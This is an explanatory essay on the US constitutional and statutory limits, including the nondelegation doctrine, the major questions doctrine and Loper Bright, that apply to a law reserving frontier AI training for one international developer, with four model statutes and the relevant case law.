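# Constitutional limits on letting a US agency decide who may train frontier AI

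## What would a law reserving frontier AI training for one international body have to do?

Training the most capable AI models takes enormous data centres, and a handful of companies, the leading ones American, do nearly all of it. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires them to have a licence. Some writers on AI risk want governments to go much further and ban such training everywhere except in one project run jointly by many states. In the United States, such a ban would need an act of Congress and a federal agency to administer it, and two legal doctrines limit what Congress can leave the agency to decide.

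*Frontier training* means training an AI model above a threshold of computing power or ability set by statute. The *regulator* is the US federal agency that would grant or refuse licences for frontier training. The *international developer* is the only body that could lawfully do frontier training, and would be created by agreement between countries. *Eligibility* is the legal right to apply for a licence, whether or not one is granted.

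### The MAGIC proposal

The clearest source for the idea of a single permitted developer is a short paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The paper argues that auditing a model after training comes too late, because dangerous abilities may appear during training. It concludes that control has to begin earlier, and that this requires giving a monopoly to one highly secure facility, or perhaps a network of fewer than ten laboratories, with a moratorium on everyone else.

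Member states would handle enforcement. Each would order the cloud-computing companies in its territory to refuse training runs above a set size, members would check on one another, and export controls on advanced chips would hold back countries that did not join. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating point operations (arithmetic steps) for a whole training run. They also sketch a lower threshold, above which national authorities would monitor and audit training without forbidding it. They expect the limit to come down over time, since better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power. Much of the legal difficulty comes from the need for someone to decide when to lower it and by how much.

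Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address political feasibility or the legislation that a ban would need. They guess that the United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoria, which would then lead to a treaty and the consortium. That order is awkward for an American drafter, because Congress would be writing an exception for a body that does not yet exist.

Miotti, one of the three authors, soon developed the plan in *Taking control* (2023), which kept the monopoly above a "moratorium threshold" and added a middle tier in which companies could train under the supervision of "MAGIC or a MAGIC-certified regulator". Under that wording, an American agency might need the consortium's approval before it could supervise American firms. A draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), followed within weeks. Miotti's emphasis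 has since moved towards prohibition. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from Miotti's organisation ControlAI, puts measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years first and international institutions second. By June 2026, Miotti was arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) for a domestic and an international ban, with no mention of an exclusive developer.

The most detailed recent proposal for an international monopoly on frontier training is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress. Member states would agree to ban all frontier training outside the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The project would contract the training out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so an American firm that could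 not get its own licence might still do the training as a contractor.

Many related proposals would not give one developer exclusive rights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict frontier development and the research behind it until the danger has passed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) would have a group of "bridge powers" build frontier models together to stay competitive and protect their sovereignty. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The announcement does not include an international licensee.

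### From an agreement to American law

An agreement between countries would create duties for the United States towards the other parties. But Congress would ordinarily have to pass a statute to make frontier training illegal for a company in California. That requires a majority in each chamber and, usually, the President's signature.

The statute would have to forbid frontier training without a licence, set the threshold for frontier training or a method for determining it, define who is eligible for a licence, put an agency in charge, and set penalties. If Congress followed the MAGIC design, the statute would also require cloud providers to refuse large training runs by anyone without a licence. It would also need a way to change the threshold and the list of eligible applicants, unless Congress meant to pass a new act each time.

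Congress usually writes the framework and leaves an agency to fill in the details with rules that have the force of law. The agency normally publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version with its reasons. It then applies the rules to license applicants one at a time.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three existing systems that an AI regulator might copy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft and then, separately, its manufacture. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a drug from early research through clinical trials to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a reactor builder to get permission both to construct and to operate. None of these agencies limits approval to a single applicant. An exclusive licence for the international developer would use their procedures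 for a different purpose, because the regulator would assess only that developer against the conditions and the law would exclude everyone else before they applied.

A company shut out in this way could sue. The court might have to decide whether the statute is constitutional and whether the regulator stayed within it and followed the required procedure. If the regulator exceeded its authority, the court can set aside its rule or licensing decision and leave the statute in place. If Congress had no power to enact the provision, the court would strike down the provision, possibly along with other parts of the statute that depend on it.

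### Two limits on what the regulator may decide

Congress has practical reasons to leave much to the regulator. Mark and Scher expect even ordinary agency rulemaking to lag behind improvements in algorithms, and Congress is usually slower. But leaving more to the regulator also makes the scheme more vulnerable to legal challenge.

The nondelegation doctrine concerns whether Congress *may* give a power away. Article I of the Constitution vests all federal legislative power in Congress, and the courts infer that Congress cannot pass that power on to anyone else. But as the law professor William Eskridge and the federal judge Neomi Rao explain in *Article I, Section 1*, Congress may leave wide choices to an agency so long as the statute contains an *intelligible principle*, meaning guidance that the agency has to follow. The Supreme Court kept to that approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*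 (2025), and it has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. If a statute does hand over too much power, clear drafting does not make it constitutional.

The major questions doctrine is a rule for reading statutes that courts use to decide whether Congress *did* give a power away. It assumes that Congress wants to make the biggest policy decisions itself. When an agency claims authority over a matter of vast economic or political significance, courts demand clear authorization from Congress, as the Supreme Court did in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Mark and Scher have no doubt that an approval system for AI would raise a major question, and point to private investment in AI of more than $100 billion in 2024 alone. If an agency loses under this doctrine, Congress can fix the problem by passing a clearer statute.

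The major questions and nondelegation doctrines both keep large choices with Congress, which may be why people confuse them. But a statute can satisfy one and fail the other. Suppose Congress wrote that the regulator "may license any applicant it chooses, or none". This clearly gives the regulator the choice, so a major questions objection would probably fail. But it gives no guidance on how to choose, so the statute would be open to a nondelegation challenge. An old statute about military supplies might give ample guidance for its own purpose but contain nothing clear enough to support a licence for AI.

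Free speech and due process objections to a training ban concern what any part of government may do to a developer. Even if all of these objections fail, there is still a dispute over whether Congress, the regulator or an international body decides who is eligible to train frontier AI.

### The baseline and four model statutes

Without a new statute, the regulator would have almost no legal authority to use. Mark and Scher concluded in September 2025 that no agency had authority to impose "upstream" restrictions on frontier AI, rather than on particular uses. The FAA can regulate AI in aircraft, and the FDA can regulate it in medical devices. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes standards but cannot enforce them.

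The closest existing law is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the government invoked for a since-revoked executive order on AI. Mark and Scher accept that, on a generous reading, the President might use the Act to make cloud providers put vetted customers first or to collect reports on large training runs. But the Act's purpose is to secure supplies for national defence, and they consider it too risky a basis for restricting AI.

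The executive has since shown that it can limit the use of some AI models without Congress. According to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. Miotti adds that the order barred foreign nationals from using them and that Anthropic had to disable both. This is a considerable power over finished models, but it is not a power to license training, let alone to grant one body an exclusive licence.

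The four model statutes all begin with the same ban:

> No person may conduct frontier training in the United States without a licence from the regulator.

Under **Statute A**, Congress itself names the only eligible applicant.

> Only the international developer may apply for a licence. The regulator must grant the licence if the international developer meets the security conditions in section 4. "Frontier training" means training an AI model with more than [number] operations.

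Under Statute A, the regulator only checks conditions that Congress wrote and has no say over who is eligible. Its discretion also depends on how the law defines frontier training. A threshold set as a number of operations leaves it almost none. A threshold of ability leaves more room for judgment. For example, the bill summarized in the Sanders office's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and someone has to judge when a system does. Congress would also have to decide on timing. It could wait until the international agreement exists, or it could ban all frontier training at once and let the exception take effect when the international developer is ready. The second option would halt all frontier training until then.

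**Statute B** keeps the ban and leaves eligibility to the regulator under a stated standard.

> The regulator shall determine by rule who may apply for a licence. It shall admit only applicants whose frontier training would not create an unreasonable risk to public safety or national security.

Under Statute B, supporters of MAGIC would get their monopoly only if the regulator chose to grant it. The regulator could instead approve three American companies and reject the international developer, and a later administration could try to reverse either decision with a new rule. Statute B may be tempting because it is the easiest of the four to write before any agreement exists.

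**Statute C** consists of Statute A and one further clause.

> Beginning five years after this Act takes effect, the regulator may by rule admit other applicants if it finds that they can conduct frontier training as safely as the international developer.

Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals to limit AI development treat the limits as temporary, but few explain how they would end. Finke looked for models in earlier agreements, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None set out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly covered withdrawal by a single state, so the drafter of Statute C would have little to copy. Finke also discusses a different kind of loosening, since states would raise the computing limit in stages,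 while Statute C keeps the limit where it is and lets more applicants in.

Under **Statute D**, later decisions of the international body change what American law requires.

> The threshold for frontier training is the figure that the council of the international developer has most recently published. Any person the council has approved may apply for a licence.

A drafter might combine both sentences or use only one. Statute D fits the international proposals best, because nearly all of them assume that somebody will keep making decisions after the agreement is signed. Examples include the falling threshold in the MAGIC paper and Miotti's certified regulators. Finke recommends a fixed period of restrictions, after which a new international organisation would specify when development can safely go ahead. If Congress gave its conditions automatic effect in American law, it would be enacting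 a version of Statute D.

American influence inside the body might soften the political objection. In Forethought's design, most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States could reach with its own votes, although major ones need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. But a government representative would hold the American seat on the board, and Congress would not vote on a change to the threshold in its own statute.

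## When must Congress speak clearly before an agency may decide who trains frontier AI?

An administration that wanted to control frontier training without a new act of Congress would have to find the power in a statute written for some other purpose. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried something similar with coal power and lost in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), now the leading case on the major questions doctrine.

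### The power plant case

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act directs the EPA to limit pollution from power plants and other industrial sources. The agency identifies the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", weighing cost and other factors. It then sets a limit that a plant could meet by using that system. Subsection (d) extends this process to existing plants, but only for pollutants that the Act's other main programmes leave out. The EPA had used it only a handful of times since 1970. Its rules under section 111 had always relied on measures that made the individual plant run more cleanly, such as scrubbers.

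In the Clean Power Plan of 2015, the EPA decided that such measures would cut carbon dioxide emissions too little. It therefore treated "generation shifting" across the whole electricity grid as part of the "best system". Coal plants would generate less power and gas plants more, and wind and solar would replace some of the output of both. The owner of a coal plant could comply by running it less, investing in cleaner generation or buying emission credits, but no existing coal plant could meet the limit just by improving its own equipment. The EPA projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The government expected the rule to cost billions of dollars, close dozens of coal plants and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs.

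The plan never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the next administration repealed it. After an appeals court overturned the repeal, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the EPA had lacked the authority.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA*, accepted that generation shifting could count as a "system" in the dictionary sense. In an ordinary case, that plausible reading might have been enough. But the EPA had found a sweeping new power in an old and rarely used provision. It was deciding how much of the country's electricity should come from coal, rather than how cleanly a plant could run. The EPA had admitted in a budget request that understanding the grid took expertise it had not traditionally needed. And Congress had repeatedly rejected bills to create a carbon trading scheme.

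Roberts therefore required "clear congressional authorization" and did not find it in the Act. Almost anything could be a "system", he wrote, and "shorn of all context, the word is an empty vessel". The EPA could not change the scope of its authority to regulate greenhouse gases, but it kept that authority, as the law professor Jonathan Adler (2022) points out in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an article named after the case.

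The government pointed out in the case that other parts of the Clean Air Act allow emissions trading. Roberts answered that companies in those programmes trade to meet a cap that Congress has fixed, or one that depends on an objective measure such as the safe concentration of a pollutant in the air. He distinguished those caps from one the EPA could set "wherever the Agency sees fit". In a statute on frontier training, Congress could likewise fix the number of operations itself or leave the regulator to choose it.

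Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Congress writes broad provisions because it knows it cannot foresee every problem and wants an expert agency to handle new ones, even big ones, as they arise. Few fields, if any, fit that argument better than AI, but only three justices accepted it.

### How courts apply the doctrine

As the lawyer Louis Capozzi (2025) explains in *In Defense of the Major Questions Doctrine*, courts first decide whether the agency is claiming a major power. If it is, they then decide whether Congress clearly granted that power.

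There is no formula for what makes a power major. In a separate opinion in *West Virginia*, Justice Neil Gorsuch collected some triggers from earlier cases. An agency may be answering a major question if the matter has great political significance or is the subject of "earnest and profound debate across the country". The same may be true if its rule governs a significant portion of the economy, makes private parties spend billions of dollars, or intrudes on matters that states normally regulate. Roberts, writing for the majority, put more weight on history and considered it a warning sign when an agency claims a vast power it has never used before.

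In earlier cases, the Supreme Court refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco under its authority over "drugs" and "devices". It stopped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from halting evictions nationwide during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also blocked a federal workplace safety rule that would have required 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests.

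*Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), a licensing case, is closer to AI training. The Attorney General could revoke a doctor's licence to prescribe certain drugs if the licence was "inconsistent with the public interest". He claimed this let him act against doctors who prescribed drugs for assisted suicide, even where state law allowed it. The Court refused to accept that Congress had given him such a broad and unusual power by implication.

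Gorsuch again offered the fullest guidance on what counts as clear authorization. In his view, courts should look at how the provision fits into the whole statute and distrust indirect wording. They should compare the statute's age and focus with the problem the agency wants to solve. They should also count it in the agency's favour if the executive adopted its interpretation early and has long held it, and be more sceptical if the new power doesn't match the agency's usual mission and expertise.

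The Court applied the doctrine again in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The HEROES Act of 2003 lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" student aid programme rules in connection with a war or national emergency. Citing the COVID-19 emergency, the Biden administration tried to use this power to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. Eligible borrowers would have had up to $10,000 forgiven, or up to $20,000 if they had received Pell Grants, which go to poorer students.

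Roberts, again writing for six justices, began with the ordinary meaning of the words. He reasoned that to "modify" a programme is to make modest adjustments, and that the plan did much more than "waive" existing rules because it replaced them with a new and far larger forgiveness scheme. He then added the major questions doctrine. As Capozzi recounts, no Secretary had claimed a power of this size under the Act before, the cost was about ten times the amount that had been enough to trigger the doctrine in the eviction case, and Congress had debated loan forgiveness at length. Kagan replied that Congress had deliberately given the Secretary broad power to help borrowers in an emergency, and that the plan fell well within it.

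*Nebraska* is a more worrying precedent than *West Virginia* for anyone who hopes to regulate AI by emergency order. The EPA relied on a single vague noun in *West Virginia*. In *Nebraska*, the government lost even though it relied on the HEROES Act, which was only two decades old, dealt specifically with student loans and expressly covered emergencies.

### A constitutional safeguard or ordinary reading?

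The justices who apply the doctrine disagree about why it exists. Gorsuch thinks it protects the separation of powers. Courts already require clear wording before they conclude that Congress meant to punish past conduct or strip a state of its immunity from lawsuits. They assume Congress does not want to test the limits of the Constitution unless it says so. Gorsuch would require equally clear wording before an agency can decide an important policy question, because Article I leaves lawmaking to Congress.

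Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion in *Nebraska*, called the doctrine a tool for finding the most natural reading of a statute, not for departing from it. In her example, a parent gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. A babysitter who takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel, has gone beyond the instruction, even though the trip is fun, because a parent who wanted that would have said more. But context could show that the parent did mean it, for example if tickets to the park were on the kitchen counter.

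Roberts did not choose between these accounts in *West Virginia*, where he cited both the separation of powers and a practical understanding of what Congress intends. In his article *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the law professor Jed Shugerman finds that Gorsuch's account describes what the Court does more accurately. *West Virginia* supports that view, since Roberts rejected a reading that he accepted as linguistically possible.

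Capozzi defends the doctrine on five grounds and argues that any one of them is enough. He argues that it enforces Article I, spares courts from deciding whether a broad statute is unconstitutional, fits how people expect important powers to be granted, has roots in nineteenth-century cases about railway commissions, and protects the balance between Congress and the President.

The last and most practical argument concerns the President's veto. If an agency claims a sweeping power under an old statute and both houses of Congress vote to take it away, the President can veto the repeal, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override. An agency that wins in court can therefore keep a power that most members of Congress oppose. Capozzi also thinks the major questions doctrine does less damage than the nondelegation doctrine. Striking down a statute endangers every rule an agency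 has made under it, whereas a major questions ruling blocks only the new use.

The law professor Kevin Leske disagrees, arguing in *More Major Questions Hypocrisy* (2026) that the doctrine moves policy choices to judges instead of returning them to Congress. He says broad wording is often the compromise that got a bill passed, and a court that narrows it changes the bargain. Judges also decide which questions are major, using criteria loose enough to support almost any answer. Leske adds that the practice of the first Congress does not support the idea that the Constitution originally required such a rule. He also draws on Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in the tobacco case, which pointed out that voters can hold a President responsible for an agency's conspicuous decision.

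Leske's criticism is strongest where Congress has deliberately written a broad law about the problem the agency is tackling. It is much weaker where an agency wants to use a law about military supplies to license AI. Still, he has a point that these rulings are not neutral. If a court held that the regulator had no power over frontier training, every company could keep training until Congress passed a clearer law.

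The difference between Gorsuch's and Barrett's approaches matters most to a drafter when a statute is clear about its purpose but vague about a particular power. Under Barrett's approach, a court could consider that Congress had created the regulator specifically to control frontier training. Gorsuch's approach gives the court more reason to require that the statute grant the power expressly.

### Could an agency license training under existing law?

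The Defense Production Act of 1950 has the most promising wording. It lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A government lawyer could argue that large data centres are facilities, and that reserving them for one approved developer allocates them.

The rest of the Act makes that argument hard to defend. Before the President can use the allocation power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the market. Congress wrote these conditions with shortages in mind. Mark and Scher accept that advanced chips might count as scarce, but not an AI model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), because anyone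 who has the weights can copy them. The Act also lets the government collect information and penalize hoarding. None of these powers amounts to a rule that a company needs permission to train a model on its own computers. A court applying Gorsuch's clues would see an old statute about supply that has not been used as a safety licensing law.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, shows how far an administration has been willing to stretch the Act. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests, but not to get permission. Critics said that the order misused the Act because it aimed to prevent future dangers from AI rather than to secure supplies. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, and as Mark and Scher note, nobody had challenged it in court by then. No court has therefore ruled on whether even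 the reporting duty was lawful. Fifteen months of collecting reports would also be weak evidence of a settled interpretation, and no evidence of a power to grant or refuse licences.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is a broader emergency law, but the President can use it only after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This power could cover a foreign company that rents American computing power to train a model. Executive Order 14110 relied on the Act for a plan to make cloud providers report such customers.

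That reasoning is much harder to extend to a licence for American companies. The government might argue that foreign investors give foreigners an interest in the property of most large AI developers. But that would turn a law about foreign threats into a general power over domestic industry, the sort of move that failed in *West Virginia*. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court also held that the Act does not include a power to impose tariffs. A company with no foreign interest in its computers or models would fall outside the Act. Mark and Scher accept that emergency powers might support restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency, but a permanent licensing system is meant to work before one happens.

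The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. An American company that trains a model in Texas with American staff is not exporting anything. But the Act also covers some domestic activity, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. That is why the Commerce Department's 2026 order about two Anthropic models could have such a large effect at home. A similar order might stop foreign nationals from working on frontier training, which would seriously hamper laboratories that employ many of them. It would not stop a laboratory from continuing with American citizens, and it could not make an international body the only lawful developer.

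An administration that combined the three laws would get reports on large training runs, some control over foreign customers and staff, and perhaps priority access to computing power for defence. It would still lack the basic ban on unlicensed training that all four model statutes contain.

### Would a new licensing law raise the same problem?

Mark and Scher expect any approval system for AI to raise a major question. They are almost certainly right about a system that an agency sets up under existing law. The private investment they cite is about twice the sum at stake in the eviction case, and the agency would be claiming a power no agency has used before.

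The major questions doctrine is less certain to apply to a new statute. Large effects do not always trigger it. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked the vaccine-or-test rule for workplaces but on the same day allowed a vaccination requirement for millions of staff at health facilities that receive federal funds. The health department had long set conditions for those facilities, so the requirement fitted its usual work. Much of what troubled Roberts in *West Virginia* would also disappear if Congress passed a licensing law for AI, because the agency would be relying on a new statute about AI and Congress would have adopted the policy instead of rejecting it. The money at stake and the political controversy would remain, and those may be enough on Gorsuch's list, so a cautious drafter should assume that a court will treat the question as major.

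But an agency that faces a major question can still win if its authority is clear. In a 2019 opinion that Capozzi quotes, Justice Brett Kavanaugh described two ways Congress can grant that authority. Congress can expressly decide the major question itself and leave the agency to carry out the decision, or it can expressly give the agency the power to decide the question.

Statute A itself decides who is eligible, so a company it excludes has no agency decision about eligibility to challenge. Statute B expressly leaves that decision to the regulator, which "shall determine by rule who may apply for a licence". Statute B should survive most major questions objections, though delegating so large a choice might still violate the nondelegation doctrine.

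Mark and Scher sensibly advise that Congress need not list every measure the regulator may take, but that the statute must make clear that each falls within the regulator's authority. Their account of *West Virginia* could mislead a drafter, however. They write that generation shifting was outside the plain reading of the Clean Air Act, but Roberts accepted that it could fit the word "system". An AI statute could likewise be worded broadly enough to cover a power without being clear enough to grant it.

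Others are more pessimistic. In Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), two former Federal Communications Commission officials considered a 158-page Senate bill for a new commission to oversee digital technology, and concluded that nobody could know whether the commission's important decisions would survive, because the Court's triggers for the doctrine are so vague. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees a "narrow path" for federal regulation of models whose weights anyone can download. The worry about the Senate bill is reasonable for a commission with a general mandate over competition, privacy and national security, but it applies much less to a short statute that bans one activity and names one exception.

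### Gaps that could bring the doctrine back

Even a statute as direct as Statute A will leave gaps, and a company could raise the major questions doctrine whenever the regulator fills a large one.

Congress is most likely to leave the computing threshold unclear. The MAGIC paper predicts that this limit will fall over time, so Congress might let the regulator "adjust" it. Courts would probably uphold small changes. But in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected an interpretation that would have required EPA permits for millions of smaller emissions sources, including hotels and office buildings. A regulator that lowered the computing limit until it covered ordinary companies and universities would face the same objection. Congress could reduce the risk by stating how far the limit may fall and what evidence would justify lowering it.

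Statute B might not clearly authorize the regulator to limit frontier training to one developer. Its standard is whether an applicant's frontier training would create an unreasonable risk. Suppose the regulator decided that competition between developers was itself dangerous and that having only one developer was the only safe arrangement. An excluded American company could not then become eligible by adding security measures, much as a coal plant could not have met the Clean Power Plan's limit by installing equipment. The company could argue that Congress had told the regulator to judge applicants, not to redesign the industry. If Congress wants to allow a monopoly, it should say that the regulator may limit eligibility to a single applicant.

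Statute A does not specify whether the international developer's licence would cover a contractor hired to do the training, as in Forethought's plan. If the regulator allowed OpenAI to train models on the developer's behalf, a rival could argue that Congress had never authorized an American company to return to frontier training as a contractor. Stating in the statute whether the licence covers contractors would settle the question.

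Drafters also often include a general power to waive or modify requirements for unexpected events. After *Nebraska*, such a clause would support modest exceptions, perhaps for a short delay in an inspection, but would be a poor basis for admitting a second developer or suspending the ban. Statute C avoids this problem by stating that the regulator may admit other applicants, and when.

The regulator might also try to use its licensing power to limit publishing research, selling chips or releasing existing models, on the grounds that safe training requires it. Even if its power to license training were undisputed, these limits could lead to years of litigation, as happened to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over a type of licence it had less clear authority to issue. In 2023 a federal appeals court held in *Texas v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the Commission's power to license nuclear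 materials did not extend to a private store for used fuel away from any reactor. The court cited the major questions doctrine in support. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2025 because the challengers were not entitled to bring the case, and it did not decide whether the Commission had the power.

Closing all these gaps in advance may be harder politically than legally. The former officials writing for Brookings, who worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, say its ambiguity was essential to getting the votes. Justice Antonin Scalia called that act a "model of ambiguity". Members of Congress who agree that someone should control frontier training may disagree about the threshold, the contractors or the monopoly, and vague wording would let them vote for the same bill. The regulator would then have to interpret that wording. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer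 to an agency's interpretation, even on questions too small for the major questions doctrine.

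## What did the end of Chevron deference change for an AI regulator?

Under the rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of a vague statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If Congress now created a regulator to license frontier training, the regulator's freedom to decide would depend much more on how Congress worded each power.

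### From Chevron to Loper Bright

*Chevron* concerned the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The EPA let states treat all the polluting equipment in one plant as a single source, so a company could replace a machine without a new permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. The Court upheld this using a two-step test. It first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, in which case Congress's answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the Court asked only whether the agency's answer was "permissible".

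The Court later justified this approach by presuming that Congress wanted agencies to settle whatever a statute left unclear. An agency could also change its interpretation, and the new one could displace an earlier court ruling unless that court had found the statute unambiguous.

By 2024, the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* for eight years, and it had exempted major questions from the doctrine. Even before *Chevron* ended, a regulator that interpreted a vague phrase in a statute as giving it the power to create a monopoly would probably have received no deference. The 2024 change therefore matters most for the smaller questions that any licensing agency has to answer.

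*Loper Bright* began as a dispute over who pays for observers on herring boats. A 1976 fisheries law lets the government require vessels to carry observers who collect data. It requires three groups to pay for them, including foreign vessels and the large North Pacific fleet, but does not mention Atlantic herring boats. In 2020, the National Marine Fisheries Service required those boats to pay too. It estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, enough to cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20%. Two groups of fishing companies sued, and both lost in appeals courts that relied on *Chevron*.

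Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. The Act requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts noted that the same section makes courts defer to agencies on facts and policy but does not require this for legal questions. He also rejected *Chevron*'s presumption that Congress leaves wording unclear so that agencies can settle its meaning, because Congress often does so by accident. In his view, every statute has one best meaning, and a court has to find it: "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." The Court sent both cases back without deciding who should pay for the monitors.

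### Kagan's question about AI

Justice Kagan used AI as an example to defend *Chevron* when the Court heard the companion case, *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, in January 2024. She asked Roman Martinez, a lawyer for the fishing companies, to imagine that Congress had passed an AI law that gave an agency many powers. She said the law would be full of gaps, because Congress "can hardly see a week in the future" on AI. She asked whether Congress would want judges or people who know about AI to fill those gaps once the normal methods of interpretation had run out. She added that agency officials have to consult the public and report to an elected President.

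Martinez replied that Congress must set the rules for AI and can give an agency some discretion over policy, but that courts must interpret the law once Congress has written it. He called it a fiction that ambiguity in a law delegates power to an agency, and cited an article Kagan had written 20 years earlier.

Justice Kavanaugh offered a more practical answer. He said Congress often tells an agency to set "reasonable" or "appropriate" limits, which lets the agency respond to conditions five or ten years later. Martinez agreed. This addresses much of Kagan's concern, but only where Congress can foresee that it will need flexibility. The power to set an "appropriate" computing threshold would not necessarily help the regulator resolve an unexpected dispute over what counts as an AI model.

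Kagan also asked whether Congress could write *Chevron* back into law. Martinez thought not, because that would take a core power away from the courts. In *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* (2024), from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball disagreed, pointing out that the majority in *Loper Bright* had relied on a statute, not the Constitution. An AI law could in principle require courts to defer to the regulator. But Justices Thomas and Gorsuch wrote separately in the same case that this kind of deference is unconstitutional, and the majority left the issue open. Giving the regulator specific powers would be safer than relying on a general instruction to defer.

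### What agencies kept

Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), courts still give an agency's interpretation weight according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Roberts wrote that an interpretation may be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since, and especially informative if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. The regulator would therefore do well to publish its interpretations early, with its technical evidence. But a judge who still thinks the agency is wrong must rule against it.

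An agency has much more freedom when Congress has expressly given it a choice. Roberts's examples include a law requiring nuclear companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define. Other statutes let an agency fill in the details of a scheme, or use flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". In these cases, a court decides how far the power extends and checks that the agency has reasoned properly within it. The law professor Mila Sohoni, in *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), observes that none of Roberts's examples contains a special formula, so Congress does not need one to grant such a power. She adds that courts must uphold decisions that fall within it.

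Roberts had tested the boundary between law and policy at the *Relentless* argument by asking who decides what is reasonable if Congress tells the Department of Transportation to set "reasonable" limits on truck length. Martinez said that the department could choose among policies, within limits that a court would enforce. But he thought a court should decide whether a truck was travelling in "interstate commerce", because that was a question about what the law means. A computing threshold is more like the length limit. Whether a developer is "international" looks more like the interstate commerce question, unless Congress gives the regulator the power to define the word.

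An agency's discretion has limits even when a statute uses flexible words. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), Congress had told the EPA to regulate power plants if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The Supreme Court held that the agency could not make that finding while ignoring the cost.

Courts also still defer to agencies on facts and policy, and the Supreme Court reinforced that deference in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court ruled that the board should have paid more attention to the extra drilling and refining the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh explained that courts interpret statutes for themselves, but when an agency exercises discretion granted by a statute, they ask only whether its decision was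 reasonable and reasonably explained. He urged particular restraint over technical and predictive judgments, such as how much an environmental study needs to cover.

The same approach should help an AI regulator. Suppose a licence required security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. A court would decide what that condition meant, but it would be reluctant to second-guess the regulator's finding that a particular data centre failed to meet it. *Seven County* is an imperfect precedent, though, because the environmental law in that case only requires agencies to study the effects of their decisions. A company that has lost the right to train a model could expect a court to review the regulator's decision more closely.

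### How much freedom express powers give in practice

After winning at the Supreme Court, the fishing companies lost again in July 2025, when Judge William Smith upheld the monitor rule without *Chevron* in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. The fisheries law lets the agency adopt measures that are "necessary and appropriate" for managing a fishery. Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* (2025) reported that Smith found Congress had "explicitly delegated discretionary authority". Smith also relied on a "default norm" that businesses pay the cost of complying with regulations, as quoted in Saving Seafood (2025), an industry news site.

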